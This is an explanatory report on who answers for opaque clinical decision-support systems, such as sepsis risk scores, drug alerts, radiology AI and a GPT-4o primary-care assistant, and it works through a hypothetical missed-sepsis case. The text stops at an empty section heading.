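# Accountability and contestability of opaque clinical decision-support systems

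## What do opacity, accountability and contestability mean in clinical care?

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a patient-specific recommendation, score or alert to someone making a care decision. Hospitals and clinics use them to catch dangerous prescriptions, spot patients who are getting worse, read scans and check diagnoses. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces computer-based versions to the 1970s, when people were already asking who would be at fault if a doctor followed a recommendation that nobody could properly explain.

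That question has become more pressing as software built from past patient data has come into use alongside software that follows written rules. Often neither the clinician nor the patient can find out why a system gave a particular output. This opacity makes it harder to ensure that someone can answer for a decision (accountability) and that a person who thinks the decision is wrong can have it reviewed (contestability), both of which medicine ordinarily expects.

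### Four kinds of system

Sutton and colleagues classify clinical decision-support systems by where their logic comes from. In a knowledge-based system, people write the rules, typically as IF-THEN statements. In other systems, a statistical or machine-learning method estimates from past data how a patient's details relate to an outcome, without anyone writing down the rule.

Drug-safety alerts are among the most widespread forms of decision support, and most follow written rules. *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* describes an alert system for transplant recipients that checks prescriptions against laboratory tests. Physicians must respond to its level 1 alerts by either stopping the medication or overriding the alert.

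The Epic Sepsis Model, a machine-learned risk score from the American health-records company Epic Systems, works differently. It estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested its second version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient in the emergency department or on a ward a score from 0 to 100, and it alerts staff when the score passes a set threshold. In 2020, Sutton and colleagues wrote that machine-learned systems were not yet widely used. By August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals running the second version of its model.

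Image classifiers analyze scans for signs of disease. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a project in which radiologists saw the software's output at their workstations and could click to agree or disagree with it.

The newest type is the language-model assistant. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of one, AI Consult, in 16 Kenyan clinics. As the clinician fills in the patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o processes the entries and returns advice with a green, yellow or red signal, where red marks a critical concern. Clinicians may accept, modify or disregard the advice. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the assistant and in 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the result favoured the assistant but was also consistent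 with no effect.

In all four examples a person makes the decision. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition in which the software supplies knowledge and analysis, while clinicians, patients and organisations decide. Regulators draw the boundary for their own purposes, and Kenya's device regulator judged that AI Consult fell outside its remit.

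### Where opacity comes from

Opacity depends on the person, since an engineer may follow a calculation that a ward nurse cannot. In *How the machine thinks*, an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, Jenna Burrell separated three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and opacity that arises from machine-learning methods themselves and the scale at which they run. All three occur in hospitals, and they call for different remedies. A company can end secrecy by disclosing its model, and training or specialist staff can make up for a lack of technical knowledge, but neither remedy helps much when a calculation is too large for anyone to follow.

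The Epic model shows why it is useful to distinguish these. Version 1 was a penalised logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum, which a person could check by hand if they had the weights. It was also proprietary, and a clinician cannot check even a simple formula without the weights. Version 2 is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. Publishing every branch would end the secrecy, but a doctor at the bedside would still have too much to read.

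Clinicians can also lack the technical knowledge to understand rule-based systems. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* collects cases in which clinicians did not understand the formulas behind an alert, or expected an alert and saw none. In interviews for *Understanding the integration of artificial intelligence in healthcare organisations and systems*, a study of a Canadian academic hospital, a technology provider accepted that clinicians need to understand how a system reaches its output. Clinicians may need AI experts to help them do this, but the hospital did not necessarily have any, and several respondents said that better pay drew these experts to private firms.

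Systems also change after installation, often without notice to their users, and Burrell's three forms of opacity do not cover this. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, an alert about thyroid monitoring for patients on the heart drug amiodarone stopped working after someone changed the drug's internal code in another system. Nearly all health systems experience such failures, and they often go undetected, according to a survey of chief medical informatics officers summarised in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site.

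A hospital that rents a language model from an outside provider has even less control. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the provider keeps the same model under a name but changes how it delivers it, from product drift, in which the provider replaces or withdraws the model. In both cases an earlier test result no longer describes the system in use, and the result itself doesn't show this. *Silent Updates* (2026) identifies a consequence for accountability: the model in the compliance file may not be the model in use. How hospitals learn of updates depends largely on management and contracts, but updates also affect clinicians, whose knowledge of how a system behaves may become out of date.

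Pierce and colleagues add vagueness about what a system predicts as a less obvious source of opacity. A review they cite found 44 definitions of acute kidney injury among models built to predict it. Even when two models share a written definition, "patient weight" in the code may be a measured weight, an estimate or an ideal for the patient's age and sex. Until someone settles what the label means, a doctor cannot work out how to act on the prediction from an explanation of the calculation.

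### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Explainability is the degree to which people can give the reasons for an output in a form its audience understands. There are two routes to it. An interpretable model is simple enough that its own calculation serves as the explanation. Logistic regression is the standard example. It multiplies each item of patient data (x) by a fixed weight (b), adds the results, and converts the total into a probability:

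z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ, and risk = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If x₁ is the heart rate, ten extra beats a minute add exactly 10 × b₁ to z. Anyone who knows the weights can see which inputs changed a patient's score and by how much.

A post-hoc explanation uses a second method to account for a model's output afterwards, such as a heat map marking the parts of an X-ray that weighed most in a classification. It may not match what the model did. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, expect built-in explainability to be more accurate in general than methods that approximate it, though they think some of the approximations have value. Pierce and colleagues discuss the objection that the second method is itself an algorithm whose workings somebody has to trust. The reasons a language model gives for its advice deserve the same caution,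 since the same model generates them.

Approximate explanations can still be useful to developers. Amann and colleagues describe a model that researchers at Mount Sinai hospital in New York built to identify high-risk patients from X-rays. It performed far worse elsewhere because it had learned to detect traces of the machine the hospital used for intensive-care patients. An explanation method showing which features drove the predictions could have exposed the error before any clinical use.

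The same authors distinguish explaining how a system reaches its conclusions in general from explaining a single prediction. A ranking of inputs might show that blood pressure strongly affects a sepsis score across thousands of patients, but not why the woman in bed 12 scored 9 this morning. Doctors already work with this limit in laboratory testing, where they know the chemistry behind a test but cannot explain an individual result.

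### Who answers, who is to blame and who pays

Accountability is an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Each case involves a person who must answer, someone they answer to, the conduct in question, and the possible consequences. A British doctor answers to the General Medical Council for her clinical decisions, and the council can stop her from practising. A programmer who worked on the software she used may belong to the Association for Computing Machinery, which has a code of ethics, but the most it can do is end the programmer's membership, and the programmer can carry on working.

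Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame or praise, and it usually requires that the person knew enough and had enough control. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when harm occurs and nobody meets those conditions. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. Accountability, moral responsibility and liability need not occur together. An exhausted nurse who misreads a dose may deserve little blame, yet she may have to account for the error to her regulator while the hospital pays damages. A manager who ignores warnings about a faulty alert has behaved badly even if, by luck, no patient is harmed and there is nothing to compensate. Writers on medical software use the term "liability sink" for a person, usually the clinician, who takes the legal blame for failures that others largely caused.

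Three groups besides the patient influence what these systems do. Clinicians see the output and act on it. Administrators decide which systems to buy, where to run them and how many alerts the staff can cope with. Technical teams work either at the hospital, where informatics staff connect and maintain the software, or at the developer, the company or laboratory that builds and supplies it. The hospital is the deployer because it puts the system into use.

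The roles of developer and deployer can overlap. At all four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues, the sepsis model was fine-tuned on data from the site's own past patients before launch, so each site ran a somewhat different model under the same product name. These differences are a reason for local validation, which means testing a system on an organisation's own patients before or during use. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without it. Patients supply the data and bear the consequences, but they generally don't see what the system displays.

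### Contesting, overriding and refusing

An override is a clinician's decision not to follow a recommendation, whether or not anyone reviews the disagreement. Contestability requires more than the ability to override. It is the practical ability to challenge a recommendation or decision and have it reconsidered by someone who can change it. The kidney-transplant system illustrates the difference. A physician could override an alert with no further action, and the same alert came back at the next prescription, including refills. The software logged each response so that the team could later judge whether the alerts were relevant. The log could lead to a better rule, but it gave the physician no one with whom to contest the alert. The radiologists' "disagree" button went a step further because the developer received the clicks. However, the project used them as a preliminary measure of how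 often radiologists and software agreed, and measuring agreement does not get an individual mammogram reconsidered.

Being free to override advice does not guarantee good decisions either. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a familiar worry, but clinicians can also make mistakes by rejecting sound advice. In the Kenyan trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal and rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 195 in full, 573 in part and 232 not at all, and the panel thought their choices were clinically justified in only 284 cases. If nobody reviews an override, it can therefore hide a clinician's mistake as well as the software's. Clinicians also have nothing to override when a score stays low and no alert appears.

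A doctor can refuse to use the system at all, or a patient can refuse to have it used in her care. Refusing doesn't require anyone to reconsider anything, but it does require knowing that the system is there. Patients in the Kenyan trial knew because the researchers told them about the AI tool when asking for consent. When a score runs in the background for every inpatient, no such conversation takes place unless the hospital arranges one.

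### A hypothetical case

Lowering the alert threshold of a sepsis score catches more cases but interrupts staff with more false alarms. Wong and colleagues calculated the threshold at which the model would flag 60% of the encounters that ended in sepsis, and it ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis. The model also seemed weaker on sepsis that begins in hospital than on sepsis already present on admission. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

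Suppose a 67-year-old man is on a surgical ward four days after a bowel operation. His hospital runs a proprietary sepsis score that updates every 15 minutes. The hospital's technical team tuned the model on past patients before launch. A committee of administrators and senior clinicians then set the alert threshold at 35, after seeing that a lower one would cause many more false alarms. Ward staff can read the current score in his record, but no one in the hospital can see how the model calculates it.

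At ten in the evening the man's score is 18. Soon after midnight a nurse records a faster pulse and a slightly raised temperature, and the score rises to 27. A junior doctor covering several wards sees him at half past one, notes that there is no sepsis alert, attributes the fast pulse to pain and asks for repeat observations. By three o'clock the score is 31, and it stays there. At half past seven the day team finds him confused, with low blood pressure. They suspect sepsis, take blood cultures and start antibiotics.

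A later review of the record places the onset of sepsis at about three in the morning, four and a half hours before treatment began. The man spends nine days in intensive care and goes home with lasting kidney damage. Nobody had told him or his family that software was scoring him.

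## Who is responsible for a recommendation nobody can explain?

The man in the hypothetical case left hospital with damaged kidneys, and his family could reasonably ask whose fault that was. The junior doctor who saw him at half past one is the easiest person to name. But other people built and tuned the score and decided that it should not trigger an alert below 35. Nobody at the hospital could tell the family why his score stopped at 31.

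### Knowledge and control

Moral responsibility usually requires enough control over an action and enough understanding of it and its likely consequences. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, trace both conditions back to Aristotle. Lack of control does not excuse someone who lost it through recklessness, such as a surgeon who operates drunk, and ignorance does not excuse someone who was negligent in not knowing.

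Habli and colleagues test the conditions on AI Clinician, a system that researchers at Imperial College London built to recommend treatment for sepsis. The software uses 48 items from a patient's electronic record to recommend how much fluid and blood-pressure-raising medication to give in each four-hour period. It learned from the outcomes of thousands of past patients. In 2020 its developers were still testing it on old records, and no one was following its advice.

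A doctor using such a system meets both conditions for the decision whether to follow its recommendation. Habli and colleagues regard this account as incomplete, because she cannot change the calculation once it is under way, see how it arrived at a dose, or be sure that it reflects what she is trying to achieve. For example, patients lose fluid in ways that no electronic record captures, so the software may recommend more fluid for someone who visibly has too much already. A doctor might also disregard a wildly abnormal blood result as a sampling error, where the software would treat it as accurate.

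A doctor at the bedside has a fair chance of catching mistakes like these, but plausible advice is harder to deal with. If she works out her own answer every time, the system adds little, and if she accepts the advice unexamined, she has even less knowledge and control than before. She could decide first and consult the system afterwards, but Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that this helps only when the two agree. That seems slightly too pessimistic, since a disagreement can at least prompt her to examine the patient again. However, she still doesn't have the system's reasons to weigh against her own.

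The developers are no better placed. They could not write down everything that matters in treating sepsis, partly because doctors treat it in different ways and best practice keeps changing, and many of the software's outputs are opaque even to them. The safety engineers, whose job is to show that the system is acceptably safe, can neither fully measure the risk to patients nor easily reduce it. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved "robustly" meets the traditional conditions of knowledge and control, and that developers and safety engineers should be part of any assessment of responsibility. People who do not meet these conditions robustly still have some knowledge and some control.

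### Who knew what on the night

AI Clinician recommends treatments, whereas the score on the surgical ward only gives warnings. It gave none that night, so nobody followed bad advice. Responsibility depends on what each party knew, could have found out and could have changed.

The developer knew how it had built the model and how often the model missed sepsis in testing, but it could not know about this patient and did not choose the hospital's threshold. It could have checked whether the score was less accurate for sepsis that begins in hospital, a weakness Wong and colleagues suspected in the Epic model, and warned its customers if so. It could also have let them see how the score worked.

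The hospital's committee knew that a threshold of 35 would miss some patients, because it had accepted those misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. It may not have known which patients they would be, but the technical team had past patients' records and could have counted how many surgical patients with sepsis never reached 35, without access to the model's workings. The committee also had more control over the outcome than anyone else. A threshold of 30 would have produced an alert by three o'clock, and a threshold of 25 would have produced one soon after midnight. Either would have meant more false alarms for staff looking after other patients, so 35 may have been a defensible choice, but only if the committee had looked at figures like these.

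The junior doctor knew about the fast pulse, the slight temperature and the bowel operation four days earlier. He could have opened the record and seen that the score had climbed from 18 to 27. He may not have known that no alert meant only that the score was below 35, and whether that was his fault depends on what the hospital had taught him. He could have ordered blood tests or asked a senior colleague to see the patient, but he had no say over the model or the threshold, and he had several wards to cover.

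The later review put the onset of sepsis at about three, so the doctor may have been right at half past one. The worst failure came afterwards, when the score stood at 31 for more than four hours and nobody had the job of looking at it. The doctor had asked for repeat observations. He deserves less blame if nobody took them, or if somebody took them and did not call him, than if he saw them and did nothing.

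Each party therefore had some relevant knowledge, or could easily have got it, and could have acted on it, but none had all of it. Philosophers and clinicians disagree about how to describe a situation like this.

### Too few candidates for blame, or too many

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer explains in the manual what the machine will do, and an operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results. If someone burns his house down with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias argued that this arrangement no longer works for learning machines because their behaviour changes in use. A programmer who writes every line can find and correct any error, but a programmer who trains a neural network cannot read what it has learned.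 If the system keeps learning after delivery, the programmer also has to let it make mistakes, since that is how it improves. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that they will cause harms for which no one can justly be blamed.

One of his examples is a system that identifies lung-cancer cells in biopsy images, for use in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but as a result it tells some healthy people that they have one. Having an expert check each diagnosis would solve the problem, but the system exists because these places have no expert.

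Matthias's argument is strongest for systems that keep learning while in use. If the score on the surgical ward stopped learning before launch, as is common, the hospital could have tested the exact version it was going to run, so unpredictability is a much weaker excuse. Even in the lung-cancer example, somebody decided which kind of error to prefer and can be asked to defend that decision.

The "problem of many hands" describes the sepsis case better than Matthias's gap does. So many people contribute to an outcome that it becomes hard to say who is responsible, even if each of them fully understood their own part. The problem is older than Matthias's gap and can arise without a machine that learns, even in a hospital that runs entirely on paper charts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes how it happens when people and technology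 share a task and affect each other's work.

In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) build on the idea of many hands with the example of a "digital tumor board", a neural network trained on doctors' past decisions that scores the treatment options for a patient with breast cancer. Suppose it recommends surgery, the doctor agrees, and the patient is seriously harmed because her general health made surgery dangerous. The doctor, the hospital, the software company and its developers could all plausibly be held responsible, and there is no settled way of choosing among them. Bleher and Braun call this diffusion. It can lead to the bystander effect, where everyone present assumes that somebody else will act, but it can also prompt an organisation to share responsibility more fairly. Bleher and Braun argue that a responsibility gap arises when people manage diffusion badly, so it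 is avoidable. On the surgical ward, the hospital could have avoided it by making someone responsible for patients whose scores were rising but still below the threshold.

### Who ends up with the blame

When responsibility is unclear, people may still settle on someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human operator nearest to an automated system its "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and in her metaphor the operator absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system.

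Lawton and colleagues apply the idea to medicine with their term "liability sink", by analogy with the heat sink that draws unwanted heat out of a machine. Their argument is moral as well as legal. They think it unfair for clinicians to bear the consequences of recommendations they could neither shape nor understand, particularly when supervising the software adds to their work. In their example, a system recommends that a patient with diabetes start insulin. The clinician may not know that the system is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and it may make her more likely to question her own assessment.

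*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, an article on personal moral responsibility, notes that a lawsuit hurts the clinician personally and professionally even though an employer will usually pay any damages. Meanwhile, the software company has little incentive to make its product better than profit requires. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians often feel responsible even when the organisation is at fault, and that some suffer depression, post-traumatic stress or worse. Many normally get some comfort from learning what went wrong and changing their practice, which is difficult if nobody can explain why the software erred. Lawton, a clinician, lists being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests.

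Clinicians sometimes accept this position willingly. In *Should Physicians Take the Rap?* (Lang, Kostick-Quenet and Smith, 2025), the clinicians studied disagreed about whether responsibility gaps exist but agreed that the physician is responsible. It was sometimes unclear whether they thought this right or merely inevitable. In interviews for *Expectation management in AI*, physicians said they should be accountable for the system's errors, while other groups generally expected the company to be accountable, either alone or jointly with the user. A doctor's willingness to accept blame is admirable, but it is weak evidence that she deserves it, and it makes it easier for everyone else to stop asking who else is responsible.

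### The case against a gap

Some philosophers deny that these systems create a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard, whose argument Bleher and Braun summarise, points out that people routinely assign responsibility in complicated situations. For example, they hold a dog's owner responsible for damage the dog does, even though she did not directly control the dog and could not have foreseen the damage. By the same reasoning, a hospital could be responsible for its software simply because the software is its own. The comparison shows that a society can decide in advance who must answer for a harm, but it is less convincing about blame, since a careful owner may have to pay for the damage without having done anything wrong.

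Another reply is that whoever chose to use the machine is responsible. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, attribute this view to Ezio Di Nucci, who holds that people who delegate a task remain responsible for the result. On this view, clinicians who have software run a lottery for scarce hospital resources are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board. A different reply appeals to professional standards. If doctors properly tested a tool, showed that it improves care and adopted it as normal practice, then a doctor who relies on it has done nothing wrong even when it errs. On this view, a patient harmed by the error has suffered a misfortune for which nobody is to blame.

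Lang and colleagues reject both replies, using the case of a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. Lang and colleagues object that the appeal to standards assumes what it needs to prove, that following normal practice is enough to make an action right. Tracing shows that the radiologist helped to cause the death, but causing a harm is not the same as deserving blame for it, and in real hospitals many others contribute too. They also find it strange to give the radiologist all the blame just because a machine cannot be blamed.

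They go on to separate four duties that an opaque system makes harder to fulfil:

- anticipating when, or for which patients, the system will be wrong
- explaining its output to the patient or family
- answering for harm after it has happened
- preventing the same error from happening again.

Splitting the problem up like this makes the disagreement more manageable. In the sepsis case, the hospital's board can require the committee to justify its threshold whether or not anyone was to blame. The board can therefore close the gap in answering for harm by deciding who must answer, and Tigard and Di Nucci are persuasive on that point. But if the committee chose the threshold of 35 on good evidence and the doctor examined the man with reasonable care, it may be that nobody deserves much blame, as can also happen in medicine when no computer is involved.

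### How much of the problem is opacity?

Suppose the hospital had used a logistic regression with published weights, so that anyone could see how many points the man's pulse added to his score. A score of 31 would still not have triggered an alert, because the same committee would have set the same threshold. The same doctor would also have been covering the same wards. The division of labour would not have changed, though opacity may have helped to hide it, because people can't tell from a score alone what others decided about when it should trigger an alert.

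Published weights would have made a difference in the morning, when a reviewer could have seen what held the score at 31, perhaps a missing blood test, and looked for other patients with the same problem. Lang and colleagues say that with a black box it is impossible to find out what caused an error or to instruct the system not to repeat it with similar patients. That is too strong as a general claim about correction, because the hospital could lower the threshold, or the developer could retrain and retest the model, without knowing the cause. But they would have less reason to be confident that the change had helped patients like this man.

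Medicine already tolerates a good deal of opacity. The philosopher Alex London, whom both Bleher and Braun and Lang and colleagues discuss, observes that doctors often cannot fully explain their own judgements and prescribe drugs whose mechanism is unclear. He considers proof that a system works more important than an explanation of how it works. Abhishek Mishra's Oxford thesis *Black-box AI in Medicine* also argues that doctors can use such systems accountably without explanations. Giubilini, in *It is not about AI, it is about humans*, suggests that talk of responsibility gaps reveals something about health professionals' obligations that was already true before AI tools. However, a colleague can question a doctor about her hunch and ask what would change her mind, and the doctor can lose her licence. Neither is possible with a system's score, so people have to question and sanction those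 who built or chose the system.

Whether opacity is a good excuse also depends on its source. A developer that keeps the weights secret has chosen to leave its customers ignorant, and a hospital that signs the contract has accepted that ignorance, so neither can easily use it as an excuse afterwards. Ignorance is more excusable when the calculation is too large for anyone to follow. Lang and colleagues would still count it against the hospital. They borrow Holly Smith's idea of a "benighting act", by which a person culpably makes her own knowledge worse, and think that adopting a black box is such an act. But they also think that turning down a more accurate system leaves the hospital ignorant in another way, so it will be culpably ignorant whatever it does.

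If every available choice is culpable, culpability no longer distinguishes careful hospitals from careless ones. A hospital that tested the score on its own surgical patients and one that never did may be equally unable to explain an individual result, but only the second has been negligent. The argument also fits badly with the junior doctor, who joined the rota when the score was already in use.

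### Using the system to deflect blame

Clinicians can also use software to avoid responsibility. Lang and colleagues, borrowing a term from Rubel and colleagues, call it "agency laundering" when someone who has already made a decision has a machine carry it out and then claims a clean conscience. They do not think their radiologist did this, because he seriously weighed the system's judgement against his own.

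The same distinction applies on the ward. If the junior doctor suspected sepsis but did not want to wake his consultant, he might write "no sepsis alert" in the record to protect himself from blame. If he honestly treated the missing alert as one piece of evidence, along with the pain and the pulse, he would be using the software roughly as the hospital intended. He might write the same three words in either case, so a reviewer would learn more from a note of what he thought was wrong with the patient and why.

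A hospital can shift responsibility to its doctors by calling the score "advisory" and pointing out that they always make the final decision, even though it has given them too many patients to think about each one. Habli and colleagues warn against assuming that this label preserves accountability. Developers also have a commercial reason to favour the label. Lawton and colleagues note that a product sold as support rather than diagnosis reaches the market faster and more cheaply.

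### Proposals for joint accountability

Lang and colleagues want the people involved to take on responsibility jointly, even for harms that are not strictly their fault. The hospital and its staff would explain the system's recommendations to patients and answer for past harm, while the developer would anticipate errors and prevent them from recurring. They call this forced supererogation, a term they take from Shlomo Cohen. A supererogatory act goes beyond duty, and a person can normally decline to do it without doing wrong. In a forced case, accepting responsibility is praiseworthy but refusing is wrong, even though nobody could blame the person who refuses.

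Under the proposal, the hospital in the sepsis case would tell the family that a score had been running and had risen through the night, and would accept responsibility for the lost hours. The developer would find out which patients the score tends to miss. The proposal has trouble with correction, because the hospital controls much of what needs correcting. Its own team had tuned the model, and its committee had set the threshold. The proposal also relies on companies volunteering, and a company can refuse.

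Bleher and Braun would build more of this into the organisation. They want ways to monitor and control the system, a role for patients in its design, and a proper process for faults, including a place where people can have the harm done to them acknowledged. They also mention risk pooling. Lawton and colleagues describe a version from Smith and Fotheringham in which clinicians and software companies would share the cost of harm through an insurance scheme. The clinician would no longer be the only target, but the scheme on its own would not oblige anyone to find out what happened.

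*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* proposes "collective responsibility", a liability model covering all stakeholders, to keep liability from becoming diffuse. The model could easily make liability more diffuse if nobody has their own task. A systematic review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, finds that people often confuse legal liability, the clinician's duties, the hospital's governance and the vendor's obligations, and that all four remain poorly specified. In one of its examples, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lung, but it was unclear who was responsible for 12 missed cases.

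Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, usefully distinguishes three meanings of responsibility: being the author of an action and liable for it, having a duty of care for some task, and having to justify what one did. She finds that the debate about AI concentrates on authorship and liability, and to some extent on justification. The duty of care was missing on the ward. Without settling any of the philosophical arguments about blame, the hospital could have assigned a nurse or an outreach team to check on every patient whose score rose by ten points, and someone would then probably have seen the man before half past seven.

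### Systems that take several steps themselves

Agentic systems, which carry out a series of actions rather than give a single piece of advice, may make responsibility harder to assign. Matthias wrote in 2004 that a software agent acts out of its creator's sight, so the creator may learn of a fault only long afterwards. Bleher and Braun expect that as systems do more by themselves, patients will find it harder to tell what part their doctor played. Lawton and colleagues think fully autonomous systems will test the law because no clinician will be there to absorb the liability.

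These are predictions, but they are plausible. Suppose a software agent detects the man's score of 27, orders a blood test, classifies the result as reassuring, cancels the repeat observations and writes a summary for the day team. The junior doctor might never make a decision about him, and nobody could then say that a clinician had made the final decision. Responsibility would shift towards whoever gave the software permission to order tests and cancel observations. If the hospital kept a proper log, it would at least have a record of each step, which it did not have for the four and a half hours when nobody did anything.

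## How do these systems change clinical work?

In the hypothetical case, the junior doctor had no alert to respond to because the score never triggered one. When software does produce an alert or a recommendation, somebody has to check it, tell the right people and justify what they then do. Researchers who have watched clinicians using such systems describe who does this work. Some of it surprised the software's designers.

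### Three tools in one radiology service

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital for ten months from January 2019. They observed them for more than 500 hours, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. The radiologists worked in three departments, which dealt with lung cancer, breast cancer and children's bone age. Each department had a neural-network tool that had done well in published tests but gave no reasons for its results.

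Radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's output, and in every department the two usually differed. This unsettled them because they could not tell what the tool had detected that they had not. Their response depended on the department.

The lung radiologists searched CT scans, which show the chest as a stack of thin slices, for small growths called nodules. The tool then circled the spots it classified as nodules. When a circle appeared somewhere unexpected, a radiologist would enlarge the area, scroll through the neighboring slices, change the contrast and look at older scans. One radiologist who found three unexpected circles rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another worked out that two circled spots were bone. The radiologists regularly changed their minds after these checks, and when they overruled the tool, they felt more confident in their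 own answer. When the tool was out of order, one radiologist set a scan aside and pressed a technician for the missing results before reluctantly reporting without them.

Lebovitz and colleagues call these checks "AI interrogation practices". The name is slightly misleading, because the radiologists were examining the scan rather than the AI. They could not find out why the tool had circled a spot, but they could usually satisfy themselves about whether a nodule was there. That is enough for a diagnosis if the scan is detailed enough to settle the question and the radiologist has time to look.

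The breast radiologists each assessed more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on most. Their tool marked suspicious areas on the mammogram, and they generally glanced at the marks and dismissed them as false alarms. One radiologist complained that the flecks of calcium it marked looked identical to others it had left unmarked. They also refused to forgo a biopsy just because the tool had not marked an area that worried them. One radiologist had called a woman back because of an unmarked area, and a colleague who read the new images judged it harmless. Accepting the tool's result might have spared her a second visit, but nobody could be sure the result was right without years of follow-up.

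Assessing bone age is simpler. A radiologist compares an x-ray of the child's hand with textbook images, one for each year of age, and picks the closest. The tool gave answers such as 11 years 8 months, a precision the radiologists never attempted, and entered them in the draft report. The radiologists kept asking whether it relied on the wrist or the fingers, but had no way to find out. They could only recheck the same x-ray and textbook, so they mostly kept their original answer. The tool's underlying method could have produced maps showing which parts of the x-ray mattered most, but the hospital had not installed that feature. Such a map is a post-hoc explanation and might have misled them, but it would at least have addressed their question.

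Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists are more likely to examine a tool's results closely if the tool reduces their uncertainty, if they have time, and if they have other rich evidence to check it against. Their study covered three departments, too few to show which of these conditions matters most. The breast radiologists lacked time, while the bone-age radiologists had nothing new to look at. They also say that radiologists in these two departments either ignored the tool or accepted its results without much thought, and they call this close to automation. However, in nearly all their examples the radiologists ignored the tool. A doctor who does that still decides alone, much as she did before the hospital bought it, but with an extra step to complete.

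The extra step took time in all three departments, even on simple cases. Radiologists ask a colleague for a second opinion only when they are in real doubt, whereas the tools gave one on every patient. Some of that time may have been useful in the lung department, where the extra step changed diagnoses, but the researchers could not follow patients long enough to learn whether the changes were improvements. They studied a well-resourced hospital with expert staff, and they expect less careful use in hospitals that have fewer resources and buy such tools to save time.

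### Sepsis Watch at Duke

A team at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system that estimates every hour whether a patient in the emergency department will develop sepsis within the next four hours. Nurses did the first round of checking for physicians. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe the two and a half years of the project, drawing on 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. They were members of the team, so they had an interest in the project's success. One of them, the anthropologist Elish, coined the term "moral crumple zone".

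An earlier sepsis alert at Duke appeared more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. The team therefore decided that physicians would not see the new system. From November 2018, nurses from the hospital's rapid response team used an iPad to watch the emergency department remotely. When a patient was at high risk or already met the criteria for sepsis, the nurse read the record and phoned the emergency physician in charge. The nurse had no power to diagnose or treat, but if the physician agreed that the patient had sepsis, the nurse tracked the recommended treatment until staff had completed it.

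The team did not try to explain individual scores. Like the philosopher Alex London, Sendak and colleagues point out that medicine already tolerates opacity, and they add that sepsis is so poorly understood that it is unclear what a good explanation would contain. They tried to earn trust in other ways. They tested the model on Duke's own patients, ran it silently for three months, and wrote a one-page fact sheet, modelled on a drug label, with a warning that the model gives no rationale for a high score. A committee of clinical and technical leaders met every month to hear complaints from front-line staff and change procedures. An outside board monitored safety, and the clinical team discussed switching the system off if it missed its targets.

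Those arrangements show that a hospital can hold a technical team accountable for a model nobody can interpret. But they worked over months and at the level of the whole system. An emergency physician called mid-shift wanted to know why a particular patient had a high score, and no committee could explain that to her.

In early results reported in Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis*, the share of sepsis patients who received the full recommended treatment rose from 28% between 2016 and September 2018 to 63% in the following six months. The comparison had no control group, didn't adjust for other changes, and can't separate the model's effect from that of the nurses. Clinicians had told the team at the outset that most failures came from poor follow-up after someone had recognised sepsis, and under the new arrangement a nurse followed up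 every case. Nurses telephoning about patients listed by a simpler score might have achieved much of the improvement.

### The nurses' unplanned work

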